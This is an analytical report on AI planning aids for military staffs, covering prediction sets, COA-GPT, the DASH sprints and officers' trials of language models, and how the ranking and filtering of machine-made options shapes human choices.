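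For a staff, the result favours giving officers a machine's candidates while they are still developing courses of action. Early candidates can widen the search but an early ranking can narrow it, so officers can still judge the options before they see the machine's ranking. However, the experimenters made sure that every list in the trial contained the right diagnosis, and a real aid will sometimes leave out the best answer.

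### Lists with a guarantee

Statisticians have a method for controlling how often that happens. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that a program builds to contain the correct one with a chosen probability:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The designer of the decision aid chooses what error rate to tolerate. If the rate is 10 per cent, the list of candidates must include the correct answer in at least 90 per cent of cases. The usual method for producing these lists, conformal prediction, works with any model that can score the possible answers.

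Suppose a model identifies animals in photographs. The designer takes 99 new photographs with known answers and gives each a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct animal. A high score means the model did badly. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.85. For every later photograph, the aid lists each animal with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 15 per cent. If the model assigns 70 per cent to fox, 20 to wolf and 5 to dog, the aid lists fox and wolf. If it assigns 96 per cent to fox, the aid lists only fox.

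If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the correct animal is on the list. A poor model still meets this guarantee, but it does so by producing longer lists.

But the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If four photographs in five are easy and their lists contain the right answer 99 per cent of the time, the lists for the hard ones could contain it only 54 per cent of the time and the overall rate would still be 90 per cent. An officer reading a list for a hard photograph could not tell that the rate was so low.

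The guarantee also covers only which answers appear, so a designer can shuffle a prediction set into an unranked list of options without weakening the guarantee. A long list still indicates that the model is uncertain, and a list with one entry is effectively a recommendation. The aid in effect recommends an answer when the model's confidence is high and offers a choice when it is low, which is roughly what a designer would want if that confidence is justified.

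### Tests of prediction sets

For *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues collected 42,500 answers from 600 people and found that prediction sets made them more accurate than they were without help. People were also more accurate with the sets than with "top-k" lists, which always show the same number of the model's leading answers, even though both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. Prediction sets vary in length, so people can see which cases need more thought, and that may account for some of the difference. The sets did not consistently make people faster, and they could lower accuracy on groups of cases that the model handled particularly badly.

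The benefit of prediction sets seems to depend on how hard the case is. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared them with top-k lists and with the model's single best answer. On easy images, the sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes worse, presumably because the best answer was usually right and the extra ones distracted people. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. That is encouraging for planners, who often face unfamiliar problems, but the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones the designer used to set the threshold.

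Neither experiment settles how a person should use such a list, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use is "underdefined". A reader who knows that the right answer is on a list of three still does not know how likely each one is, or when to trust private knowledge that points to a fourth.

One solution is to require people to choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which people who had to do so did better than people who could also choose something else. For example, suppose people working alone are right 70 per cent of the time. With the system, the list contains the right answer in 90 per cent of cases, and in those cases people pick it 85 per cent of the time. They are then right in 76.5 per cent of all cases, even though they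 are always wrong when the list omits the answer.

The aid causes some of those errors. If people working alone would have got four in ten of the cases where the aid omits the correct answer right, restricting them to its options turns four correct answers in every 100 into wrong ones. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to limit how often this occurs, and reports a trade-off between avoiding such harm and improving accuracy. A military aid could hardly impose the restriction, since a joint commander may reject every course of action and send the staff back to develop new ones.

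### Why a plan is not a diagnosis

The coverage guarantee does not apply to courses of action, because the formula requires a correct answer Y. A designer can find 99 photographs of animals that have already been identified, but nobody has records of 99 past operations with the best plan marked on each.

The designer could use experts' choices instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to the plan that the experts prefer. Experts also disagree. The five sepsis specialists had to discuss 28 of their 88 treatment ratings, generally because their scores differed by more than three points on a seven-point scale, even though they were judging a familiar illness with few treatment options.

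Even a sound set of past cases would quickly lose its value, because the guarantee assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Animals in photographs don't change in response to the model, but an enemy who has studied past operations will try to make the next one different.

Plans also don't come from a fixed list. The program builds a prediction set by scoring every possible label and keeping those that pass a threshold. A language model that drafts four ways to cross a river has not scored the thousands of others, so the four can't be a reliable selection from a complete list.

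Evaluative AI transfers better to military planning, though the evidence has a different meaning there. In Miller's example, the diagnoses are alternative explanations for one lesion, so evidence against melanoma makes the others more likely. But two courses of action, such as an envelopment and a siege, could both succeed or both fail, and a fuel shortage that rules out the envelopment does not make the siege more likely to succeed. The aid would therefore have to test each course separately against the commander's criteria. Its output would look much like the advantages and disadvantages that a staff already records for the comparison step, and the officers would still have to weigh them and recommend a course.

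Miller intends his approach for important, infrequent decisions made by people who are accountable for the result and have time to explore. A deliberate plan for a large operation meets those conditions, but a hasty order for a company under fire does not. He accepts that Bluster may work better when time is short. The extra seconds measured in the experiments are not a usable estimate of how much time the approach would add to a staff's work, because the participants were judging incomes and word puzzles, while an officer might spend an hour checking a single claim about a bridge.

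Prediction sets could still help with smaller questions within a plan, where the answer eventually becomes known. An aid could use data from past convoys to predict that the next one will take between five and eight hours, with 90 per cent coverage, or list the types of vehicle that a blurred image might show. The staff would get a measure of the uncertainty and could work out for itself how it affects each course of action. The coverage would hold only while roads, drivers and enemy interference stayed much as they had been.

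## COA-GPT and the display of machine-made plans

COA-GPT, an experimental system from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, uses a commercial language model to draft whole courses of action, turning a written mission into orders for every unit. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) write that it can offer a commander several courses and attaches no score to any of them before the commander chooses, which is close to an unranked option set. In their tests, however, they asked for one course at a time, so nobody had to choose between courses.

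### From a mission to orders

The developers did not retrain the language model for military work. They put what it needed into written instructions that come before each request. These tell the model that it assists military commanders, who will say how many courses they want and "pick their favorite one". A few sentences of doctrine follow, listing six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The work then goes in five steps:

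1. The commander or staff supply the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their types and positions. One version also accepts a picture of the forces laid over a satellite image.
2. The model writes the courses. Each has a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit, which either moves to a point and fights whatever it meets or engages a particular enemy unit.
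3. Software turns the commands into arrows on a map, which the user sees beside the name and a short summary.
4. The user picks a course and asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model redrafts it.
5. Once the commander approves the final version, the system simulates it several times and reports how it performed.

The overview has to explain why the course is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five screening tests. The model therefore evaluates its own courses. An officer who asks for four will probably read an argument for why each one passes, so the staff still has to apply the tests itself.

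Army doctrine puts war-gaming before comparison and approval, but COA-GPT simulates a course only after the commander has approved it. This keeps simulation scores from influencing the choice, but it also leaves the commander little to base the choice on except the maps, names and overviews, which can suggest a ranking. The template numbers the courses in the order the model writes them, and Goecks and Waytowich do not mention shuffling them. Their instructions also treat the commander as the user, so the options may bypass the staff.

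### The StarCraft evaluation

The 2024 evaluation covered much less than the system's description:

| | System as described | 2024 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Courses per request | As many as the commander wants | One |
| Selection | The user picks a favourite | Nobody chose between courses |
| Feedback | Any change the user asks for | The same two instructions for every course |

Goecks and Waytowich themselves list showing commanders several options among the ways that future work could adapt the method.

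The test used a modified map of the computer game StarCraft II, with game units standing in for tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's software controlled the enemy units, which held fixed positions except for one aviation unit on a set patrol. The prompt gave the model the position of every enemy unit, which a real staff would rarely know.

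Each version of COA-GPT produced five courses, and the researchers simulated each one ten times. They compared the results with published scores for four versions of an older kind of AI that learns by trial and error over many battles. They also compared them with the results of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. A side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each of its own units destroyed.

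Without feedback, the version given only text outscored all the older AI systems on average, and the version also given an image roughly matched them. Both did better after feedback, and the best result was 3.4 per cent below the human expert's average. But even after feedback, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods while destroying about as many enemy units. The expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert and the older systems could change their orders during the battle.

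The fifty simulated battles per version are limited evidence because the game is mostly deterministic. Repeating a course of action produces much the same battle, so each average depends on little more than five plans. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, is also long out of date. The evidence for the gain in speed is stronger. COA-GPT drafted a course of action in seconds and could handle a new map without retraining, while the best of the older systems had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this map.

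The researchers used fixed feedback to keep the comparison fair. They first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, then to leave one bridge to the scout and split the other ground units between two enemy artillery positions. Scores rose after this feedback, which shows that the model could carry out a useful tactical suggestion, but not that a commander would have thought of it.

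Feedback also made the scores less variable, probably because applying the same instructions to all five plans made them more alike. A staff that corrects every option in the same way could end up with options that differ only in name.

### The July 2026 trial

The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. Amar Marathe, the programme's manager, said in a release on DVIDS, the American military's media service, that the system lets soldiers "generate and compare" options. Users can now draw on a shared map to show what they want. Researchers can also swap the system's components, so it no longer has to use the language model from 2024.

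The Army's release contains no results on which plans staffs chose or whether they chose well. It also does not explain how the screen orders the options. If soldiers now compare courses of action inside the tool, they may see measures of merit that the 2024 design showed only after approval. The Army plans to study how generative AI changes the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs, which would include the duty to recommend.

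### Plans that arrive in order of merit

Swedish researchers built scoring into their system from the start. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes the program, which positions up to 16 platoons against an enemy battalion advancing across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje. With 14 possible positions, 16 different platoons can be placed in 14¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, ways.

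The program starts with 256 varied arrangements and simulates the fighting in each. It then makes new ones by moving a platoon in a promising arrangement or by combining two arrangements, and discards the worst as it goes. For ten platoons it assesses about 4,500 arrangements in under eight minutes. Each receives a score,

X = 1.1R − 0.2B,

where R is the enemy's remaining combat value and B is the friendly force's. A full-strength armoured battalion has a combat value of 1. Lower scores are better, so the formula puts stopping the enemy well ahead of preserving one's own force.

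Schubert and colleagues' program groups similar arrangements and displays the ten best groups, rather than only the best arrangement. They reasoned, as supporters of unranked lists might, that a decision-maker who can only accept or reject one proposal has little room to use their own expertise and might end up ignoring the system. Showing the top-scoring arrangements without grouping them would not help much either, because many of them may be nearly identical.

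Each group appears as a circle marked with its rank, in a colour that runs from blue for a friendly victory to red for defeat. In the example with seven platoons, only two of the 51 groups contained a winning arrangement, so eight of the ten on the screen were the highest-ranked losing groups. If the ten circles had been unmarked and in random order, officers might have wasted time on plans that were likely to fail according to the simulation. Screening would also solve this problem and would steer the officers less. The program could remove the eight losing groups and leave the other two unranked, but the officers would then have to trust the simulation's results for plans they never saw.

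The display also shows the average positions of the arrangements in each group. The top group's average puts 4.57 infantry platoons and 0.29 of a tank platoon in one area, but nobody could order fractions of a platoon into position like this. The best arrangement in that group sends its only tank platoon somewhere else. An officer who trusted the rank and read only the average could misunderstand the plan the rank was based on.

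C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights* describes an older American project, the Artificial Intelligence Course of Action Recommender, which the Army's C5ISR Center was developing with the research organisation MITRE. The commander enters their own plan, the software tries other actions in a simulation of ground combat, and a graph compares their performance with that of the original plan. The user can select any option and watch a replay of the simulated battle.

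With this aid, commanders have thought about the problem before they see the machine's answer. Officers can also check the replay. If it shows a column driving across a river where there is no bridge, they know not to trust that plan's score. But the graph clearly shows which option did best, and a commander whose own plan comes fourth may find it hard to refuse the winner in front of the staff.

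### From a score to a recommendation

A staff that has to recommend one course will find it hard to ignore a simulation score. If the screen shows 72 beside one plan and 64 beside another, an officer can justify the first by citing its score but has to find another reason to choose the second. The higher score therefore works as a recommendation even if no plan is labeled "recommended". Even if the designer hid the numbers, the scores would still have determined which ten plans to show.

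The score also includes judgments that belong to the commander. Suppose one plan in the StarCraft test gets 14 units across the river, destroys 15 enemy units and loses nine of its own, while another gets 12 across, destroys 11 and loses three. Both score 200 under the test's rules, though few commanders would call them equal, and destroying one more enemy unit would put the first plan ahead despite its heavier losses. COA-GPT could therefore outscore the older AI systems while losing more friendly units. The scoring rules that Goecks and Waytowich list also give no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

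Changing the weights in the Swedish formula can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, Plan A lets through an enemy force worth 0.10 and leaves 0.10 of the friendly force, while Plan B lets through 0.14 but leaves 0.40. Plan A scores 0.090 and Plan B scores 0.074, so B ranks higher because lower scores are better. If the designer halves the weight on friendly survivors, the scores become 0.100 and 0.114, and A ranks higher. The officers would see different rank numbers for the same battle results.

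A score also depends on what the enemy does. In the Swedish simulation, every enemy platoon follows a fixed route, and terrain and weather have no effect on the fighting. A search through thousands of arrangements will tend to find ones that exploit those routes. NATO's separate ratings against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action may therefore differ.

Suppose a forward defence succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the enemy comes by the northern road and 30 per cent if it comes by the southern one. Holding a reserve in the centre succeeds 60 and 55 per cent of the time. If p is the probability of a northern attack, the forward defence is better when

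0.80p + 0.30(1 − p) > 0.60p + 0.55(1 − p),

or when p is above about 0.56. If an aid prints one overall figure for each plan, somebody has already settled on a value of p. If it prints both figures, the intelligence officer can estimate p and the staff can do the ranking.

### What the numbers leave out

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, uses COA-GPT as a case study in a wider warning about relying on numbers in war. He recalls how the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the totals did not show how determined the Viet Cong were. He cites a history according to which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

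Part of this criticism applies to COA-GPT. Its score includes a kind of body count, since a plan earns ten points for each enemy unit destroyed, whether or not the destruction helps to take the objective. The score also leaves out morale, leadership and cohesion, which Gallitelli considers critical to the outcome of combat. Inflated figures are not a problem here, because the figures come from a game engine and not from officers trying to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites research on 752 battles that supports the use of force ratios and casualty estimates, but he objects to treating such figures as enough.

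COA-GPT's developers reply that people refine and approve the plan. Goecks and Waytowich expect personnel to adapt the model's drafts using their own expertise and knowledge of the situation. "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI—we are arming them with it," Marathe said in the DVIDS release. This answers the fear that a machine will make the decision, but it is a weaker reply to Gallitelli, because commanders can correct only the faults they notice. Several pilots in the flight-planning experiment examined the computer's route less closely than their own. The StarCraft evaluation could not detect this problem because the researchers had written the corrections in advance.

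### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Less is public about the systems that American headquarters are starting to use. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes the shortage of technical details and evaluations to military security and commercial secrecy. The Air Force has run trials comparing planning software with human planners, but there is little similar information about the two largest projects.

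Thunderforge is a planning project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In March 2025 the unit announced a prototype contract with Scale AI, with the Indo-Pacific and European commands as the first users. In its release, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the unit promises planning help, decision-support tools and automated workflows, using language models, simulations and war games played by software agents. According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, the agents will also "refine proposed courses of action".

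The Indo-Pacific Command has since tried Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, or at least planned to. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* carries a Defense One report in which Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said that Thunderforge would provide simulation and assess courses of action. It is unclear from these official descriptions whether planners see a ranking. But software that refines a plan needs some way to measure improvement, so Thunderforge probably scores plans internally even if it does not display the scores.

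The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and produce "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". Commanders make every decision, and the system does not select or strike targets on its own. The department does not mention ranking the options, but MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports officials as saying that the agents will help "recommend courses of action". The reporter may have paraphrased loosely, or some agents may recommend options while others only list them. The public descriptions are too vague to show which.

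The answer could also depend on the task. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, says Agent Network will support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning everything up to the strike. An unranked set might suit a campaign staff that has several days to decide, but not an officer who has a minute to respond to a missile launcher.

A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that officers will trust polished output that they did not build and cannot easily check. It proposes smaller headquarters that cut jobs that produce information but keep experienced officers to challenge the machines' output. Those officers can protect a commander only if they see the options first, and a system that delivers options to the commander within seconds gives them almost no time to review them.

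## The Air Force DASH experiments and the problem of too many options

A system that delivers options within seconds can deliver more than anyone can read. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams built planning aids and military operators tried them out. In the second sprint, two vendors' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. A list that long has to be shortened before a staff sees it, and shortening it can bring back the ranking that a designer meant to leave out.

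### One decision at a time

The Air Force built the sprints around a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen belong to battle management, which is directing forces during an operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that each decision feeds the next. An operator decides whether an object should become a target, then which weapon system suits it, and then what else the operation needs. Each of the three sprints covered one of these decisions.

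DASH-2, held in July 2025, covered the choice of weapon. Six companies and an Air Force team wrote the software. The developers watched battle managers work without help, then improved their tools during 45-minute simulations, often with an operator beside them. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the scenario was an air attack on enemy territory, but operators could also call on Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber operations.

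Even a strike on a single target can need several assets. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, described looking for a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. In an invented example with ten aircraft that could make the strike, six that could support it and five available data links, a program could generate 300 different packages for one target.

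The organisers asked the vendors for a ranked list of available weapon systems. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the sprints, said the machines could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants the operation to achieve. DASH-2 is therefore evidence of how much a machine can produce, but not of how people use unranked options.

### Accurate overall, wrong in places

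Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force member of Ohlund's team, gave the best-known comparison from DASH-2. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per course.

Ohlund's figures are hard to reconcile with Claude's. Ohlund said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions, while Claude's comparison of ten courses with three is only about a threefold difference. They may have been counting different things, such as single weapon matches and fuller plans.

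Claude added that the machine's courses "weren't necessarily completely viable". But the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both statements can be true, because people make unworkable plans too. If people and software each get 70 per cent of their courses right, the staff will have to find about three bad courses among ten from the software, compared with about one among three from a crew.

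One vendor's algorithm produced valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time. The Air Force estimated that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that rate above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of 300 solutions would contain 90 invalid ones, and at 90 per cent it would still contain 30.

The errors were also subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. An officer who reads only the names of the weapon and the target would see nothing wrong. A program that ignores cloud will probably repeat this mistake in every plan that uses such a weapon. This makes the errors easier to remove once somebody notices the first, but several plans can also be consistent with one another and all be wrong.

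### The 97 per cent in DASH-3

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action. Six companies and an Air Force team again built the tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Their problems included long-range strikes, moving aircraft to another base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses, and that evaluators considered 48 per cent of these viable and tactically valid. The best machine took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its courses met the same standard.

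That figure is for one vendor, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that this vendor had cleaned all the data in advance, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot parts of it under pressure.

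The human figure also needs qualifying, because the organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The comparison still had some value, since a real crisis may also bring unfamiliar problems and little time, but in a crisis the software would not receive a tidy briefing pack.

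DASH-3 also did not thoroughly test the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore score 97 per cent in DASH-3 and still choose an infrared weapon under cloud.

The score measures viability, which is a minimum standard. A plan that would work but lose four aircraft can be as viable as one that would lose none. The Air Force's accounts do not include the evaluators' detailed criteria or show whether the plan a tool ranked first was usually the best one. The result supports trusting that vendor's tool to write workable plans from prepared data, but it is much weaker support for trusting any tool's ranking of plans.

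### Five hours for one problem

Dividing 6,000 solutions among 20 problems gives 300 for each. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for one problem and 100 hours for all 20. Five officers could split the 300 and finish in an hour, but none would have read the whole list, and they would still have to compare their favourites.

Putting the solutions in random order does little to help someone who doesn't have time to read them all. Suppose an officer has 16 minutes, the time a human crew took to write three courses of action, and reads 16 of the 300 solutions. The best solution has about a 5 per cent chance of being among them, and there is about a 43 per cent chance that at least one of the ten best is. A ranking would help this officer much more, even if it put the best solution in the first 16 only half the time.

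This is a stronger objection to complete unranked sets than the general complaint that they waste the machine's knowledge. A staff can rank four courses of action itself, but it has no time to rank 300, so the order in which they happen to be listed will determine which ones anyone considers. The laboratory targeting task allowed only 18 pairings, so it offers little guidance on sets this large.

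Ohlund defends generating many plans on the grounds that nobody has to carry out, or presumably read, all of them. A bomber might approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling or jamming, and a large set of plans provides alternatives as the situation changes. If an airfield closes, the program can look for a plan that uses another. A large set can also show operators options they might not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, though a space system might do the job without putting the aircraft at risk.

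This is a good reason to store 300 solutions, but not to display them. Officers could search the stored solutions by their own criteria, for example for plans that need no refuelling aircraft. They would then narrow the options themselves, although they could search only for features that the software recorded.

### Screening, grouping and ranking

A program can shorten the list by removing plans that would not work, combining plans that are nearly the same, or keeping the ones it rates highest. Only the last method requires a ranking by merit, but the other two can also involve one.

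If 70 per cent of 300 solutions are valid, perfect screening leaves 210. If 97 per cent are valid, it leaves 291. Screening therefore shortens the list less as machines improve. The staff also needs a check separate from the program that wrote the plans, because if the program ignored cloud cover the first time, it may do so again when screening them.

A screening test can also gradually become a ranking. Whether the aircraft can reach the target is a yes-or-no question, but whether the chance of success exceeds 60 per cent depends on a score. If a designer raises that threshold until only three plans pass, the test selects the three highest-scoring plans, just as a ranking would.

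Combining near-duplicates can shorten the list further. In the invented example with 300 packages, ignoring differences in the data link leaves 60, and ignoring differences in the supporting aircraft as well leaves ten, one for each strike aircraft. But the program has to decide which differences matter, and a communications officer might care most about the data link. The program must also choose one plan to represent each group, and if it picks the highest-scoring one, it is again judging plans on merit.

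The Swedish program that positions platoons on Rådmansö discards low-scoring arrangements before it groups similar ones for display. Schubert and colleagues also made the program 256 times as likely to build on the best arrangement it keeps as on the worst. An unusual idea that scores badly at the start may disappear before the grouping begins, so hiding the ranks on the final screen would not restore it.

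The Air Force has since built a similar sequence. In May 2026 it combined tools for the three DASH decisions in a larger experiment called MASH. According to the official definitions in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool ranks the capabilities that suit each desired effect. The next tool takes a matched pair, adds whatever support the pair needs to make a course of action, and repeats this "for each of the next ranked pair". The earlier ranking therefore determines the order in which the courses are built. If the program stopped after three, it would have built them from the three top-ranked pairs, even if the screen then displayed them in random order.

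DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) adds that different companies built the tools in each simulation. The company that designs the final display might therefore believe its list is unranked, without knowing how another company's ranking shaped it.

### What a cut to three can hide

Suppose a commander wants to disable an enemy radar, and six plans survive screening. The scores are invented, and they penalise delay.

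| Plan | Score | Kept by taking the three highest scores | Kept by taking the best plan of each type, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike from the north | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| The same strike with a different jamming aircraft | 83 | Yes | No |
| The same strike ten minutes later | 82 | Yes | No |
| Air strike from the south | 77 | No | Yes |
| Missile from a ship | 74 | No | Yes |
| Cyber attack the next day | 61 | No | No |

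Keeping the three plans with the highest scores gives the staff three versions of one idea. Grouping the plans first gives the staff a real choice, but both methods drop the cyber attack, which may be the best of the six plans if the commander can wait a day and does not want to risk aircrew. A designer could shuffle the three remaining plans, delete their scores and truthfully describe the result as unranked. The officers could not know that the aid had rejected the cyber attack because it was slow.

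Cutting 300 plans to three is equivalent to halving the list more than six times, while choosing one of the three halves it less than twice. Most of the selection therefore happens before the staff begins to compare courses of action, although the staff must defend the recommendation.

Park and colleagues, who propose a system that recommends the best course outright, want its display to explain how it predicted each outcome, in which phase a course gains or loses its advantage, and what may need adjusting. That would help a staff judge the plans it can see. To check the cut, the officers also need information about the plans they cannot see:

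- how many plans each step removed, and by what rule;
- which factors went into any score, and whether the three survivors change when the weights do;
- the best rejected plan of each type, with the reason for its rejection;
- a way to open the rejected plans and put one back.

Reading a random sample of the rejected plans would catch a common fault, such as a fuel test that uses the wrong range, but would not reliably catch a less common one. If 40 of 297 rejected plans were actually good, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in 20. If only one plan were outstanding, the sample would miss it 93 per cent of the time. At a minute each, reading 20 plans would also take 20 minutes, longer than the human crews in DASH-2 needed to write their courses of action. A planning staff with several days could run this check during the operation, but battle managers would have to do it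 beforehand, in exercises.

### What the operators chose

The published accounts of the sprints do not report how operators chose among the options, including how often they took the first entry on a ranked list, how far down they read and how often they rejected every option. Air Force researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, and the public results cover speed, quantity and validity. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a later sprint in which software measured the decision process in real time, but she gives no results on how operators chose either.

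The operators' remarks suggest that they used the tools in different ways. DefenseScoop reports that battle managers felt more confident when the rankings came with reasons, but that confidence helps only if the reasons are sound. In DASH-3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the machine's courses of action "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That suggests operators expected to alter the courses rather than accept them as given, though a starting point can also keep operators too close to the machine's original course. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model of command decisions, said the tools would offer "a rich set of options" that counterbalance human biases. Without data on what people chose, nobody can tell whether the tools counterbalanced those biases or added a bias towards the top of the list.

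The answer matters more as the machine does more of the selecting. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a future in which the computer makes all the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", leaving people to "just make some final decisions". He has also compared a battle manager to a good staff officer who packages options for a general, and said that he wants computers to do that work. Doctrine also expects the staff officer to recommend one of the options. If the computer prepares the menu and the officer passes it on, the general receives the software's preference, whether or not the menu displays it.

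The Air Force could easily find out how much the order of the options affects operators' choices. Its software would need to record which options each operator opened and the rank of the one chosen. If half the operators saw the same options in random order, comparing the two groups would show how much the order influenced their choices.

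## Staffs that planned with language models

The Air Force sprints tested battle managers who had minutes to act. A planning staff may have a day or more, and must then recommend a course of action to the commander. American officers have tried language models in this slower work at three military colleges and in one brigade's field training. None of these four trials gave a staff an unranked set of options, so they offer only indirect evidence about such sets, from what officers asked a model for and how they treated its answer.

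| Trial | What officers asked the model for | Who chose the plan | Evidence collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army War College, July 2025 | Solutions to the planning problem | The team, which first took up the model's recommendation | Researchers' observations |
| Marine Command and Staff College, 2024–2025 | Mostly help with mission analysis | Student planning teams | Surveys and records of use |
| 101st Airborne brigade, reported in 2026 | Draft orders and hard questions | The commander and staff | Time taken and errors noticed |
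| Army Command and General Staff College, reported in 2026 | A complete mission analysis | Nobody, because the trial stopped before that step | Time taken and similarity to a human staff's work |

### A flawed recommendation at the War College

The Army War College has tried out Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI, in its war games. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes three weaknesses that war gamers found during a week-long game in May 2025. Donovan could not calculate, so it guessed at figures such as movement times. It could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It also lost track of earlier exchanges unless the user managed them carefully. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay for repairs, and Donovan's performance did not improve.

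*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes another game, held on 18 July. The players were on a course for officers who serve in theater army headquarters, which oversee Army forces across a whole region. Because of the earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. When they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions. Donovan, running GPT-4o, recommended a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources.

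Thirty minutes into play, the team realised that the plan would not work. One member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team was slow to adjust and nearly lost the game.

The story fits anchoring and automation bias well, but it is one remark by one team member. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Officers without AI also become attached to plans they cannot supply, and nobody counted how often that happened in these games.

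The game also did not test an unranked set of options, because Donovan gave the team a recommendation. The players might have examined each plan more closely if they had received four unranked ones. But if all four had left out the same resource limit, removing the ranking would have made no difference. The ordinary feasibility test would have caught the fault with or without a ranking, if the team had applied it before play began.

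Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they consult a model. This team had been told to do roughly that, but its members still let the model's first answer determine their approach. A delay gives officers time to form their own view but does not ensure that they do, so an organiser could ask for a written outline of the team's plan before switching Donovan on.

By contrast, Army strategists in an exercise on 1 July did not simply adopt Donovan's first recommendation, though it may have influenced them. The strategists, who were on their basic course, had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber attack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered a serious gap.

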